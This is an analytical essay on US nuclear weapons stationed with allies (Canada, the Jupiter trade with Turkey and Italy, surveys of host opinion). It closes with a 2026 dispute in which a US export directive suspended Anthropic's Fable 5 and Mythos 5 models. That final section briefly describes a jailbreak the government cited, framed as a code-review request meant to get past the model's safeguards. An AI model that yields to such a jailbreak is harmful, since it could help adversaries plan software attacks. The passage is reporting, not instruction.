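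A fast line mattered because air defence left little time for consultation. During a mock battle that NORAD staged for Kennedy in June 1963, it took about four minutes to consult Washington and Ottawa and confirm their decisions. Real leaders might have hesitated longer than the people playing them. Still, with the warheads already on the missiles, the two governments would have needed only to agree and send an order.

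At the Bomarc sites, Canadian crews loaded and unloaded the warheads, but American custodians held the keys to the missile shelters. No Canadian could enter the building where the Americans maintained the warheads, and nobody could be alone with one.

President Johnson authorised the shipment on 30 December 1963, and the first warheads landed at North Bay the following night. *Canada's Bomarc Missiles* describes seven warheads travelling to the site by road in front of reporters, and says the delivery surprised the Canadian government. A participant quoted elsewhere in the same source remembers only one warhead, and says the truck was inside the compound before the press found out. Canadian customs officers wanted to inspect the shipments like any other import. On 8 January, two hours after the third delivery, an earthquake shook North Bay, and some residents thought a warhead had exploded.

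Opposition continued after the change of government. In June 1964 about 90 peace marchers sat down in front of the main gate at La Macaza, and more protests followed that summer. The police photographed demonstrators, recorded their licence plates and passed the information to detachments near their homes. The warheads stayed, and by 1965 the Voodoo bases had Genies as well.

Canada retired the Bomarcs in 1972, and the last warheads left La Macaza that May. Canadian forces in Europe had also given up their nuclear roles by then. The Genies remained until 1984, when Canada was replacing the Voodoos with CF-18 fighters that carried only conventional weapons.

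## Ending an arrangement or adding a host

American warheads left Canada as Ottawa retired the missiles and aircraft that carried them. Elsewhere the United States often chose when to leave. It had custody of the warheads, so it could fly them home with little help. A host can also end an arrangement by ordering the weapons out. In 2009 Germany instead asked its allies to agree to a withdrawal, and they refused.

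In October 1962 President Kennedy promised the Soviet Union that the Jupiter missiles in Turkey would be removed. He did not tell Turkey, the North Atlantic Council or Italy, which also hosted Jupiters. The missiles in both countries should have been harder to remove than most, because both hosts had signed agreements for them and the council had approved the deployment.

### The promise to Moscow

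During the Cuban missile crisis, the State Department asked its ambassadors how the two hosts, Italy and Turkey, would react to a withdrawal of the missiles. Both replied on 26 October. In *American Embassy Rome Telegram 436* (1962), Frederick Reinhardt said that Italy would probably accept a withdrawal, but strongly advised consulting the Italians before Washington decided. In *Telegram 587 from Ankara*, Raymond Hare said he thought there was a good case for trading the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba. But he warned that a secret trade would depend on Soviet good faith, since Moscow could reveal it whenever it wanted to damage American relations with Turkey.

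The next evening the president's brother, Attorney General Robert Kennedy, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, alone. Dobrynin (1962) reported the conversation in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry*. Kennedy wanted the Soviet Union to stop work on its missile bases in Cuba and make the weapons unusable. In return the United States would lift its naval blockade and promise not to invade the island. Dobrynin asked about Turkey. Kennedy answered that if this was the only obstacle, the president saw no insurmountable difficulty, but he would need four to five months and could say nothing in public. He said NATO had formally decided to deploy missiles there, and announcing an American decision to reverse that would "seriously tear apart NATO".

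The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then tried to get the promise in writing, but Robert Kennedy returned his letter on 30 October. *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (1962) reports that Kennedy confirmed the understanding and gave his word, but refused to put it in even the most confidential letter because the letter might surface one day and ruin his political career.

Dobrynin was reporting to his own government, but the Americans later confirmed the bargain. Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, admitted in 1989 that he had altered Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis to hide it. The National Security Archive counts nine American officials who knew at the time. For the rest of 1962, the Soviet leadership knew more about the future of the missiles in Turkey than the Turkish government did.

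### What McNamara told Turkey

Robert McNamara, one of the nine, met Turkey's defence minister, İlhami Sancar, in Paris on 14 December. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1962), McNamara said that when the Russians compared the Jupiters with their missiles in Cuba, the United States had "firmly refused to discuss the matter with them". That claim was false. He also said that the Soviets must under no circumstances learn about this discussion with Sancar.

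McNamara also gave Sancar sounder, military reasons for removing the missiles. The Jupiters were obsolete, and Washington had expected the Soviet Union to strike them if American aircraft bombed Cuba. Another crisis over Berlin might put Turkey in the same danger within months. McNamara proposed to replace the missiles with Polaris submarines assigned to NATO's supreme commander, with Turkey helping to choose the targets. He wanted the Jupiters dismantled by about 1 April but did not tell Sancar the reason for that deadline.

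Sancar worried less about the military balance than about Turks thinking that "the best of Allies" was leaving them to a condition of "aloneness". Seydi (2010), in *Turkish–American Relations and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, finds that Turkish officials saw the Jupiters on Turkish soil as firm proof of the American commitment, a source of prestige and a way to obtain more aid. Most of them probably knew that the missiles had little defensive value. Secretary of State Dean Rusk summed up the Turkish view as "as long as they're here, you're here".

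### What the Italians suspected

Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin had not discussed the 30 Jupiters in Italy. Washington decided to remove them too, partly because a withdrawal from Turkey alone would have looked too much like a trade. Italian ministers readily accepted the military case for removal. They had taken the missiles mainly because the United States wanted them to, and in September 1962 the defence minister, Giulio Andreotti, had agreed to review their value every year and remove them once they were no longer needed.

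Andreotti objected to the date. In *American Embassy Rome Telegram 1327* (1963), sent on 9 January, Reinhardt reported that Andreotti wanted to wait until after the spring elections, because otherwise the left would claim the removal as a great victory and the right would condemn it as a great defeat. Reinhardt replied that Washington wanted the missiles out as soon as possible. About 2,000 Italians operated, maintained and guarded the Jupiters, and Andreotti said that disbanding their brigade would be a "graphic step backward", from taking part in the West's nuclear defence to having no part in it.

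President Antonio Segni accepted the military reasons for removing the missiles but feared "grave psychological and political implications", according to a summary of *American Embassy Rome Telegram 1367* (1963). He thought Italy already had too many neutralists. The Socialist leaders Pietro Nenni and Riccardo Lombardi, whose party the government relied on, were glad to see the missiles removed.

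Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor with no government post, spent three days talking to Italian leaders that January, and the U.S. Embassy in Rome (1963) cabled his impressions to Washington on 17 January. He found that the Italians agreed with the withdrawal "intellectually" but regretted losing their "one-up" position over other allies without nuclear weapons of their own. Many felt that Washington had presented them with a fait accompli. Segni was annoyed that the Americans had apparently decided during the Cuban crisis and then waited three months to tell Italy.

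Kissinger also found that "almost everyone" suspected a deal with the Russians, and the Italians were right. Some pointed to the 1 April deadline, which made little sense if the United States was only replacing old missiles with better ones. The embassy cautioned that Kissinger's own views might have influenced his report, and that Segni was partly annoyed because other ministers had kept the matter to themselves. Rusk responded by telling American embassies in Europe to be courteous to Kissinger but not to help him meet senior officials, according to the archive's note on *American Embassy Rome Telegram 1411* (1963).

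Prime Minister Amintore Fanfani, who was in Washington at the time, asked Kennedy and McNamara about a possible deal, and both denied there was one. His cabinet unanimously approved the withdrawal a week later. According to a summary of *American Embassy Rome Telegram 1469* (1963), the cabinet's communiqué mentioned only the "modernization of arms of alliance", without naming Jupiter or Polaris. The last Italian Jupiter was taken down by 23 April, five days before Italy's election.

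### Polaris in place of the Jupiters

*The other missiles of October* (Nash, 1997) reports that the American military calculated Polaris to be 27% more reliable and 25% more accurate than Jupiter, with a warhead 65% less destructive. Polaris was also twice as likely to survive an attack that came without warning, and 20 times as likely to survive one that came with warning. Three submarines with 16 missiles each would carry 48, slightly more than the 45 Jupiters, but the plan guaranteed only one submarine in the Mediterranean at any time. General Lauris Norstad opposed replacing the Jupiters because it left fewer targets covered.

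For Turkey, the two weapons also differed in how much they involved the host.

| | Jupiter | Polaris |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the missiles | Turkey | United States |
| Location | Fixed sites in Turkey | Hidden at sea |
| Turkish consent to a launch | Required | Not required |
| Turkish role | Joint control of the launch | Officers at NATO headquarters helped choose targets |
| What the public could see | Missiles on Turkish soil | An occasional port visit |

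Both hosts tried to recover what they were losing. Turkey asked for Turkish crews on the submarines. Italy wanted Polaris missiles on its cruiser *Garibaldi*, which already had four launch tubes, or at least a second key. Fanfani reportedly joked in private that the Americans would let Italy provide "the cooks". The United States refused Turkey's request. It also discouraged the *Garibaldi* plan, according to the National Security Archive, partly because Turkey would have resented better terms for Italy, and West Germany might have too.

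Turkey's foreign minister, Feridun Erkin, told Hare that Sancar was being difficult because of a "general uneasiness" that "things may be happening which affect Turkey" without its knowledge, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive. Removing the missiles was also awkward because the government had never announced their arrival. Erkin said that "everyone knew about them but didn't say much" and that "now they will begin talking," according to a January telegram from Hare (1963).

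Turkey announced on 23 January that it had accepted the exchange, but its generals would make the final decision. They had just learned that Washington planned to cut military aid to $120 million, which they considered catastrophic. State Department officials feared that the generals would stall. In March McNamara sent General Robert Wood to Ankara with permission to offer up to $150 million worth of equipment. The United States also moved up Turkey's delivery of F-104G fighter-bombers, which delayed Taiwan's by six months.

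The North Atlantic Council had even less influence. Some of its members learned of the Italian withdrawal from the newspapers. White House briefing papers, which Nash quotes, recommended informing the council without giving it an opportunity for "divisive discussion or action". When the council met in late February, it concluded that it did not need to approve an accomplished fact.

The United States kept its promise to have the replacement ready first. One submarine was in the Mediterranean before crews began dismantling the Jupiter missiles in Italy on 1 April, and a second was there before they began in Turkey on 15 April. The USS *Sam Houston* visited Izmir that week, and a Turkish headline read "Submarine which scares Soviets is in Izmir". The last Jupiter in Turkey came down on 24 April, nearly six months after Robert Kennedy had promised Dobrynin that the missiles would be gone in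 four or five months.

### Thor's retirement and the quiet withdrawals

Ending the Thor arrangement was much easier for Britain. In May 1962 McNamara warned London that American support would end in 29 months. Britain had its own nuclear bombers and a low opinion of the missile, so it retired the last Thors in August 1963, more than a year before support was due to end. August 1963 was also about the earliest that either government could have ended the arrangement alone under the notice terms of the 1958 agreement.

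American officials had hoped that Thor's retirement would make the Jupiter withdrawal look routine, since both missiles were obsolete. But Britain had months of warning, its own nuclear weapons, and no reason to think the United States had traded Thor away. Turkey had no nuclear weapons of its own, and dismantling began there four months after McNamara's proposal.

The withdrawals of the 2000s caused even less trouble. The United States removed its last bombs in Greece from Araxos air base in 2001, and Greece gave up its pilots' nuclear role. In June 2008 Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists reported that the United States had also removed its bombs from Lakenheath in England, where it had once kept about 110. Those bombs were for American aircraft, so their removal took no nuclear role away from British crews. Both countries remained in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group.

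Neither withdrawal involved an ultimatum or a crisis, and by then few Europeans expected a war with Russia. Secrecy also spared the governments a public argument about whether the United States was abandoning anyone. But secrecy makes it hard for voters and parliaments to tell when the weapons come back. In July 2026, 18 years after Kristensen's report, German journalists could say only that American bombs might be at Lakenheath again.

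### What a host can lose without a breach

Italy and Turkey both signed new agreements in the spring of 1963, so the United States did not violate the old ones by removing the Jupiters. But the hosts lost their power to veto a launch, because they had no key to the submarines' missiles. They also lost the prestige of having the Jupiters, and Italy's ministers could not choose a removal date that suited their election. The United States still had to consult Italy before using nuclear weapons based there, but this gave Italy no say over weapons at sea.

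Turkish officials also negotiated without knowing how badly Washington needed their consent. Kennedy had promised Moscow a date for removing the missiles, and if Turkey had delayed, he might have had to break his word to Khrushchev or reveal the deal. If Turkish officials had known this, they could have demanded much more than some extra aid and a port visit, so the deception probably saved the United States money as well as embarrassment.

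Nash concludes that the United States went behind its allies' backs and "bartered away part of" their security to protect its own. He also thinks the exchange left both hosts better defended and did no serious damage to relations with Turkey at the time. Each host got back more than 2,000 skilled technicians for other work and no longer had a conspicuous target on its soil.

Kennedy's defenders can add that Turkey's part in a war over Cuba would probably have begun with a Soviet attack on the Jupiters, so an informed Turkish government might have welcomed the deal. But it might have refused, as it had when the Americans suggested cancelling the missiles in 1961, and a leak during the crisis could have ruined the deal. These risks are a strong argument for not consulting Turkey on 27 October, but a weaker one for misleading Sancar seven weeks later, when the Soviet missiles had left Cuba.

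In France, Pierre Gallois called the claim that Polaris would modernise the deterrent "a swindle", and the Gaullist press cited the withdrawal as a reason for France to have its own force. In Turkey, the full effect came later. İsmet İnönü, who had led the government during the crisis, told parliament in 1970 that Turkey had learned of an American deal with the Soviet Union. It is still unclear how Turkey found out.

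### New hosts in 2026

Since the Cold War the number of American bombs in Europe has mostly fallen, but in 2026 NATO governments began to discuss putting them in more places. On 1 June the *Financial Times* reported that the United States was talking to its allies about basing dual-capable aircraft in additional countries. According to the Arms Control Association, Poland and Lithuania confirmed two days later that they had begun talks with Washington about their part in nuclear deterrence, and Poland's deputy defence minister, Paweł Zalewski, said his country wanted to play "an important role".

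On 17 June Finland's parliament voted to lift the national ban on nuclear weapons. The defence ministry had proposed the change in March so that Finland could make full use of NATO's deterrence. The vote removed a legal obstacle but did not bring any weapons into the country. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, had already warned that if Finland placed nuclear weapons on its territory, it would become a threat to Russia and Russia would respond.

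The NPG met in Brussels the next day and issued its first statement on nuclear deterrence since 2007. Its members agreed to modernise NATO's nuclear capabilities and strengthen its planning. The statement did not name any new host.

Basing aircraft in a country is a smaller step than basing bombs there. Poland could receive American dual-capable aircraft, or have its own pilots certified, while the bombs stayed in Germany or Italy. Spreading the aircraft out would make them harder to destroy in a single attack. But in a crisis someone would have to bring the aircraft and the bombs together, which would take time and might look to Russia like preparation for a strike. Canada's negotiators faced the same problem when they tried to keep essential parts of their weapons in the United States.

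Poland, Lithuania and Finland joined NATO after 1997, when the alliance told Russia that it had "no intention, no plan and no reason" to deploy nuclear weapons in new member states. That was a statement of policy in the NATO–Russia Founding Act, not a binding treaty. Governments that want to drop it argue that Russia's invasion of Ukraine has removed the conditions it depended on. Dropping it would still be a larger change than adding a base in one of the older host countries.

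The American offer came at an uncertain time. On 18 June Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a six-month review of American bases and forces in Europe. He said Europe had to lead its own conventional defence, and that American contributions to NATO would fall if other allies did not spend enough. According to the *Financial Times*, the nuclear talks were meant to show that the American nuclear commitment would still continue.

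Reinhardt's 1962 telegram gives a reason to doubt that aircraft alone would reassure a host. He thought the number of American troops in Italy mattered more to the public than the kind of weapons they had. If the review sent troops home while more countries received nuclear-capable aircraft, new hosts might feel less safe despite gaining a nuclear role.

Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, made a similar point in *Foreign Affairs* in October. In InoSMI's Russian translation, *Европа оказалась в “ядерном тупике”* (2026), he describes a meeting at which someone asked senior diplomats from several European countries whether they still believed that the United States would defend them, and nobody raised a hand. Another participant reasoned that if allies do not expect the United States to defend them at all, they will not expect it to use nuclear weapons for them. That reasoning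 is hard to fault, though one meeting is weak evidence about a whole continent. Daalder wants France and Britain to take on more of Europe's nuclear deterrence while the allies repair the American guarantee.

### Terms for a joining state

Before a country accepts aircraft or bombs, it can try to agree on how they would leave, starting with **notice**. Britain had 29 months' warning about the Thor missiles, and Turkey had four months' warning about the Jupiters. Officials who planned a withdrawal from an Asian host in 1972 thought 12 to 18 months would be enough. A host that has bought aircraft and built vaults needs time to find another use for them and to prepare its public. The supplier has a reason to keep notice short, because a long warning gives a hostile host time to seize the weapons. Coded locks make seizure less of a danger than it was in 1962.

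A yearly review, like the one Andreotti accepted, would also help. If both governments regularly reviewed whether the weapons were still useful, a withdrawal would look less like a sudden loss of interest. But the United States did not wait for the first review in Italy, so a host would also need a promise that weapons would be withdrawn only through the review process, except in an emergency.

A promise of replacement can leave a host worse off if it covers only military effect. Polaris could do most of what the Jupiters did, and more safely, but Turkey went from sharing control of a launch to advising on targets. A host that cares about its veto, its pilots' role or the visible presence of American forces should have that written into the agreement. It can also require the replacement to arrive before the old weapons leave, the part of McNamara's offer that worked well. Equal treatment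 is harder to obtain because a concession to one host leads others to ask for the same, as in the dispute over the *Garibaldi*.

**Bargaining with a third party** is the hardest subject to settle in advance. Russia objects strongly to American nuclear weapons near its border, so it might offer a lot to have them removed, and more for a base in Poland or Finland than for one in Belgium. A new host could ask the United States never to trade the weapons away. No president is likely to agree, because a trade might one day prevent a war. Even if one did, the host could not detect a breach that only nine people knew about.

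A duty to consult the host before making an offer is more realistic, though it would probably have an exception for emergencies, as NATO's rules on using the weapons do. The host could protect itself better by fixing its compensation in advance, with a set notice period, a named replacement and a set amount of aid, whatever the reason for the withdrawal. The United States could still make a secret bargain in a crisis, but it would gain less by hiding it from the host afterwards.

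## Checking whether hosts were reassured: statistics and surveys

Turkish officials saw the Jupiter missiles as proof that the United States would defend Turkey, but one country's archives cannot show whether stationing such weapons usually deters attackers or reassures hosts. Political scientists have therefore compared hosts with other countries over several decades, and pollsters have asked Germans, Italians and others about the American nuclear bombs. Deterrence and reassurance need separate tests because, by Denis Healey's rule of thumb, reassuring an ally takes much more than deterring an attacker.

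### Attacks on hosts and on other countries

A nuclear power can publicly promise to defend an ally, and it can also base nuclear weapons on the ally's territory. Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014), in *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, asked whether the weapons add anything to the promise. A public promise is hard to abandon because breaking it would damage the protector's reputation. Moving bombs abroad takes money and effort up front, whether or not the protector later defends the ally.

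In *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs* (2014), Fuhrmann and Sechser identified all 23 publicly known foreign nuclear deployments between 1945 and 2000 and compared the hosts' risk of attack with that of other countries. Hosting made no detectable difference to that risk. An alliance with a nuclear power did reduce it, and by far more than an ordinary alliance. They conclude that the case for keeping American bombs in Europe is particularly weak, since a promise backed by weapons based elsewhere should deter just as well.

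With so few deployments, a study could miss a real effect. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of the 23 deployments lasted 20 years and that each host would have had a 2% chance of attack per year without the weapons. That implies about nine attacks in total, or four or five if the weapons halved the risk. But even if the weapons did nothing, there would be five or fewer attacks about one time in ten by chance, so it would be hard to tell the two cases apart.

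*Being There* uses a broader measure, the location of American military capabilities. In data since the Second World War, it finds that deterrence succeeded more often when a larger share of those capabilities was on an ally's own territory, and failed more often when a larger share was nearby but outside the country. Both studies could be right if, as Raymond Aron thought, troops on the spot help to deter attackers and bombs add little to that effect.

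### Where suppliers put the weapons

All such comparisons have a selection problem, because suppliers do not choose hosts at random. If they send weapons to the countries in most danger, those countries may be attacked as often as others even though the weapons protect them.

Suppose nuclear weapons halve a host's risk of attack, from 4% to 2% a year in an exposed country and from 2% to 1% in a sheltered one. A simple comparison of hosts with other countries would then misstate the effect, whether the exposed countries or the sheltered ones received the weapons.

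| Countries that receive the weapons | Yearly risk in hosts | Yearly risk elsewhere | Apparent effect of the weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 2% | 2% | None |
| Sheltered | 1% | 4% | Risk falls by three-quarters |

Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as the size of a country's army, but not for a threat that only its leaders knew about. They also disagree about how suppliers chose hosts. *Nuclear Strategy, Nonproliferation, and the Causes of Foreign Nuclear Deployments* (2014), which covers the same years as Fuhrmann and Sechser's study of deterrence, finds that suppliers mainly wanted to protect allies and project military power, and that preventing allies from building their own weapons played little part.

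*Understanding Foreign Deployed Nuclear Weapons*, by Sorg, looks only at American deployments, which reached 14 countries from 1954 onwards. Allies that another state had targeted in a military dispute were no more likely than other allies to host weapons. Allies with larger armed forces were more likely to host them, as were allies with at least a pilot plant for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. The odds of hosting in a given year were roughly three to four times as high for allies with such a plant, though the estimate is imprecise. Sorg's explanation is that the United States used the weapons to reassure allies strong enough to act independently.

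If so, hosts should have suffered fewer attacks than weaker countries even without the bombs, so the bombs look less effective than Fuhrmann and Sechser's result suggests. But past disputes are a poor measure of danger in Cold War Europe, because the Soviet army threatened West Germany every year, whether or not there was an incident. If the weapons worked, they would also have reduced the number of disputes, making hosts look safer than they would have been without them.

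Potential hosts also help decide where nuclear weapons are deployed. *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* points out that a threatened state may refuse foreign nuclear weapons if it fears they will drag it into a war. Most NATO governments refused the Jupiters, and the two that accepted may have differed from the others in their politics as well as the threats they faced.

Research on nuclear threats has a similar weakness. In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, Downes and Glaser (2026) argue that both sides of the debate over whether such threats can force an opponent to act have paid too little attention to selection.

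### Guarantees and new nuclear programmes

An ally that is promised protection might also decide not to build its own bomb. *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber, 2013) combined a statistical analysis of many countries with a study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. It found that security guarantees significantly reduce the tendency to pursue nuclear weapons. This is an average effect with exceptions such as France, which built a bomb while it was an American ally.

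Selection could bias this result in either direction. The comparison would understate the effect of guarantees if the United States gave them to the countries most tempted to build a bomb, and overstate it if the United States protected only countries that were already willing to go without one. The finding also concerns guarantees in general, so it does not show that basing weapons in a country works better than a promise alone.

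An ally may also forgo nuclear weapons because it fears losing its protector, rather than because it feels safe. Gene Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) argues that West Germany gave up its nuclear ambitions partly because the United States threatened to withdraw its protection. West Germany's restraint is therefore good evidence that the United States had influence over it, but weaker evidence that West Germans felt reassured.

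According to *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire*, an ally that believes its protector would use nuclear weapons to defend it may fear that the protector will use them unwisely. The ally may then distance itself from the protector or build up its own forces, possibly including nuclear ones. In the 1960s, West Germany worried about unwise use as well as abandonment.

South Korea, Bleek and Lorber's main case, is again debating whether to build nuclear weapons. Chevreuil notes in *Friendly Proliferation* (2026) that President Yoon Suk-yeol brought the debate to presidential level in 2023 when he spoke of the country's capacity to build them. A joint declaration with Washington that year calmed the debate without ending it. North Korea's arsenal is the main reason for the debate, but doubts about American protection have intensified it.

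### What Germans thought in 2020

The most detailed survey of a host country is *German views on US nuclear weapons in Europe* (2021). The polling company YouGov put the same statements to 101 of the 709 members of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, in June and July 2020, and to 2,020 members of the public that October. People could answer "I don't know" or use a six-point scale, which the researchers reduced to agreement or disagreement.

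| Statement about the American weapons in Germany | Parliamentarians: agree / disagree | Public: agree / disagree |
|---|---|---|
| They deter nuclear attacks on NATO countries | 57% / 40% | 34% / 42% |
| They deter non-nuclear attacks on NATO countries | 40% / 39% | 38% / 36% |
| They give Germany political weight within NATO | 53% / 46% | 37% / 40% |
| They give Germany special influence on US nuclear policy | 24% / 75% | 23% / 55% |
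| The US should withdraw them without preconditions | 32% / 60% | 41% / 31% |
| The US can withdraw them if it agrees further arms control steps with Russia | 55% / 40% | 49% / 24% |

Only about a third of the public thought the weapons deterred a nuclear attack, which is their main purpose. Parliamentarians had more faith in the weapons but were even less willing to use them. The survey described a war with Russia in the Baltic states and offered four ways to use the weapons. On average, 7% of parliamentarians and 14% of the public agreed with using them. Even if Russia had already set off a demonstration explosion over an unpopulated area, only 13% of parliamentarians and 18% of the public supported a similar explosion in reply.

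Someone can hold both views by believing that the bombs would deter Russia even if Germany would never want to use them. But the answers cast doubt on whether a German government would let its aircraft take off with the bombs. The survey did not ask about an attack on Germany itself, and many respondents might have answered differently if it had.

Only 26% of parliamentarians and 21% of the public agreed that the weapons could be removed in exchange for more American troops. The parliamentary figures are rough, since even a random sample of 101 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

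### After the invasion of Ukraine

Germans had opposed the weapons for decades. *German public opinion on nuclear weapons*, which reviews polls from 2000 to 2023, finds opposition to hosting and using them in almost every survey before February 2022. War on the Rocks' *How Germans Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bomb* argues that this opposition was never as deep as many people thought.

For *Hawks in the making?* (2023), Onderco, Smetana and Etienne surveyed the same people in September 2020 and June 2022, before and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Support for withdrawing the weapons fell, and respondents became more favourable to nuclear deterrence and more willing to use nuclear weapons. Since both surveys polled the same people, the change cannot be due to a difference in who was asked. But the second survey took place four months into the war, so it could not show how long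 the change would last.

Accepting the bombs is still different from accepting their use. In January 2025, Battistelli and Farruggia (2025), in *Public Opinion Between Rearmament and Crisis of the Nuclear Taboo*, asked 802 Italians to choose between two statements. Of these, 81% chose the statement that nuclear weapons are "fundamentally different" from conventional ones and their use is always wrong. Only 10% chose the statement that nuclear weapons are merely more powerful and their use may sometimes be appropriate. Neither statement fit people who think nuclear weapons are fundamentally different but would use them in an extreme case, so the 81% may overstate how many Italians think their use is always wrong.

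Experiments that describe a specific emergency find more support for using nuclear weapons. Battistelli and Farruggia discuss one that showed Americans, Britons, French people and Israelis an invented news story about terrorists preparing a chemical attack on their capital. In the story, a nuclear strike had a 90% chance of destroying the target, against 45% for a conventional one. Battistelli and Farruggia think ordinary polls capture considered opinions and experiments capture emotional reactions. A government asking voters to support a nuclear mission in a crisis would have to deal with both.

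### Hosting and control

The German survey suggests that people distinguish hosting weapons from controlling them. Among parliamentarians, 53% thought the bombs gave Germany weight in NATO, but only 24% thought they gave it special influence on American nuclear policy. The public made the same distinction less sharply. Neither question covered Germany's veto over its own aircraft, so the answers do not show whether people knew about it or found it reassuring.

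The National Interest's *Will Russia’s War on Ukraine Lead to Nuclear Proliferation in Europe?* describes a European survey by Lauren Sukin and Alexander Lanoszka in which 66 to 85% of respondents trusted NATO's nuclear decision-making. Sukin still thought that worries about who would decide to use nuclear weapons, and why, helped explain the appeal of a national arsenal.

In April 2025 the polling company IPSOS asked 9,026 people in six countries whether they were for or against "a EU joint nuclear deterrent, independent of the United States". *Deterrence Without Federation?* (Nicoli, 2025) reports that 58% were in favour, 12% were against and 30% were neutral. Support ranged from 50% in Germany to 63% in France and Poland. Only 27% of all respondents wanted the EU to become a federal state.

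Nicoli concludes that Europeans want a shared deterrent but not the shared sovereignty it would need. That may be true, but a federal state would also share power over many things besides defence. The question about the deterrent did not say who would order its use, so some supporters may have assumed their own government would have a veto. Nicoli also cites a Polish poll from February 2025, in which more than half of about 1,000 adults favoured hosting nuclear weapons under a sharing arrangement.

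The best test of whether control matters would be to describe the same weapons to different groups and change only who decides whether to use them. An experiment by Sorg and Julian Wucherpfennig came close. In September 2022 they asked some Czechs to imagine that the United States would send 20 nuclear bombs, which Czech aircraft could use "subject to joint decision-making". But no group was told that Washington would decide alone, so the experiment could not show whether the joint decision made a difference.

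They had run a similar experiment in Germany that May and June, telling some participants that the United States would withdraw its nuclear weapons, half its troops, or both. Hearing that the nuclear weapons would be withdrawn increased support for a German bomb, as one would expect if the American weapons had been a substitute for one. But none of the withdrawal scenarios reliably made people feel more threatened, and some made them think war or nuclear use was less likely. Only about 30% of the German participants believed that American forces were there to protect the host country.

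In the Czech Republic, by contrast, the prospect of receiving American troops and nuclear bombs together increased support for Czech nuclear weapons. Many of the effects in both countries were too small or inconsistent to be sure of, and people may react differently to a real withdrawal than to an imagined one. Even so, the experiment gives little support to the idea that American nuclear weapons make ordinary people in a host country feel safer.

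### Ministers and voters

The archives contain much more evidence of reassurance, but mostly among officials. The Turkish and Italian ministers who regretted losing the Jupiters were responding to a real withdrawal and had to deal with its effects on their careers, armies and relations with Washington. Most of the Germans in the 2020 survey had no such responsibilities, and about a quarter of the public had no opinion on whether the bombs deterred attacks.

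The two groups can also want different things from the same weapons. Fuhrmann and Sechser's results suggest that Turkey lost little protection when the Jupiters left, since it kept its alliance with the United States. But a study that counts attacks cannot measure what else Turkish ministers lost, such as their veto over a launch.

Polls alone also don't show what a host will do. In 2020 more Germans supported than opposed withdrawing the bombs unconditionally, yet the bombs stayed and Germany later ordered new aircraft to carry them. Parliamentarians, who had to approve the money for the aircraft, opposed an unconditional withdrawal by almost two to one.

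## Judging a supplier's hold over AI models: two disputes of 2026

No American president has had to decide in a war whether to release a nuclear weapon to an ally, so the evidence on nuclear sharing comes from archives, surveys and counts of attacks. Two disputes in 2026 involving Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, gave more direct evidence about control over AI. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its two newest models, and everyone lost access. The other dispute began earlier in the year. The government was itself the user, and the Pentagon treated Anthropic's hold over its models as a threat to national security.

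### The June suspension

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it wanted selected organisations to use to defend software against attack. In early June it extended access to European organisations, and Canada gained access too. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, for a smaller group of users, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Customers used both models over the internet and did not hold the weights.

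On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an export-control directive. Export controls let the government restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knows of no earlier case in which the United States used them against a particular AI model. The directive told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. It did not order a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, so American citizens could lawfully have kept using both models.

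Anthropic shut off the affected models for everyone the same day and left its older models running. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), a press release, cites reports that the company could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives only the broader reason that the company had to "ensure compliance".

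The reported explanation is plausible. If, to use invented figures, a model had 60 million users who were foreign nationals and a nationality check caught 99% of them, 600,000 people would still have had access in breach of the order. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreigners living in the United States and cut off Americans abroad. Many businesses had also built the models into software that sent requests automatically, so Anthropic could not always tell who was behind a request.

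Washington reportedly refused to exempt Britain. At the G7 summit in Evian, European leaders met President Trump, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and other AI companies. They did not discuss the directive and reached no conclusion, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. A partial release on 26 June restored access for American organisations, and the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after the order.

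Anthropic switched the models off, but the government decided that foreigners should lose access and when they could have it back. Anthropic could object, and perhaps sue, but it chose to comply. Allied governments could only ask. Nobody needed their consent, so they had no decision to delay, whereas Canada had been able to put off accepting warheads for its Bomarc missiles.

### The jailbreak

The government cited national security and the need to protect important emerging technologies. As far as Anthropic could tell, the government was specifically worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards are supposed to prevent. Fable 5 was good at finding weaknesses in software, and an adversary who got past the safeguards might have used it to plan attacks.

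Anthropic replied that the letter contained no details and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. As the company understood it, the method was to ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if the government withdrew models over a flaw this narrow, no leading company could release anything new.

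The company conceded part of the government's case. It did not think any developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and it expected that someone would eventually find a method that defeated Fable's safeguards very broadly. It also accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to set out a transparent process for doing so, based on technical facts.

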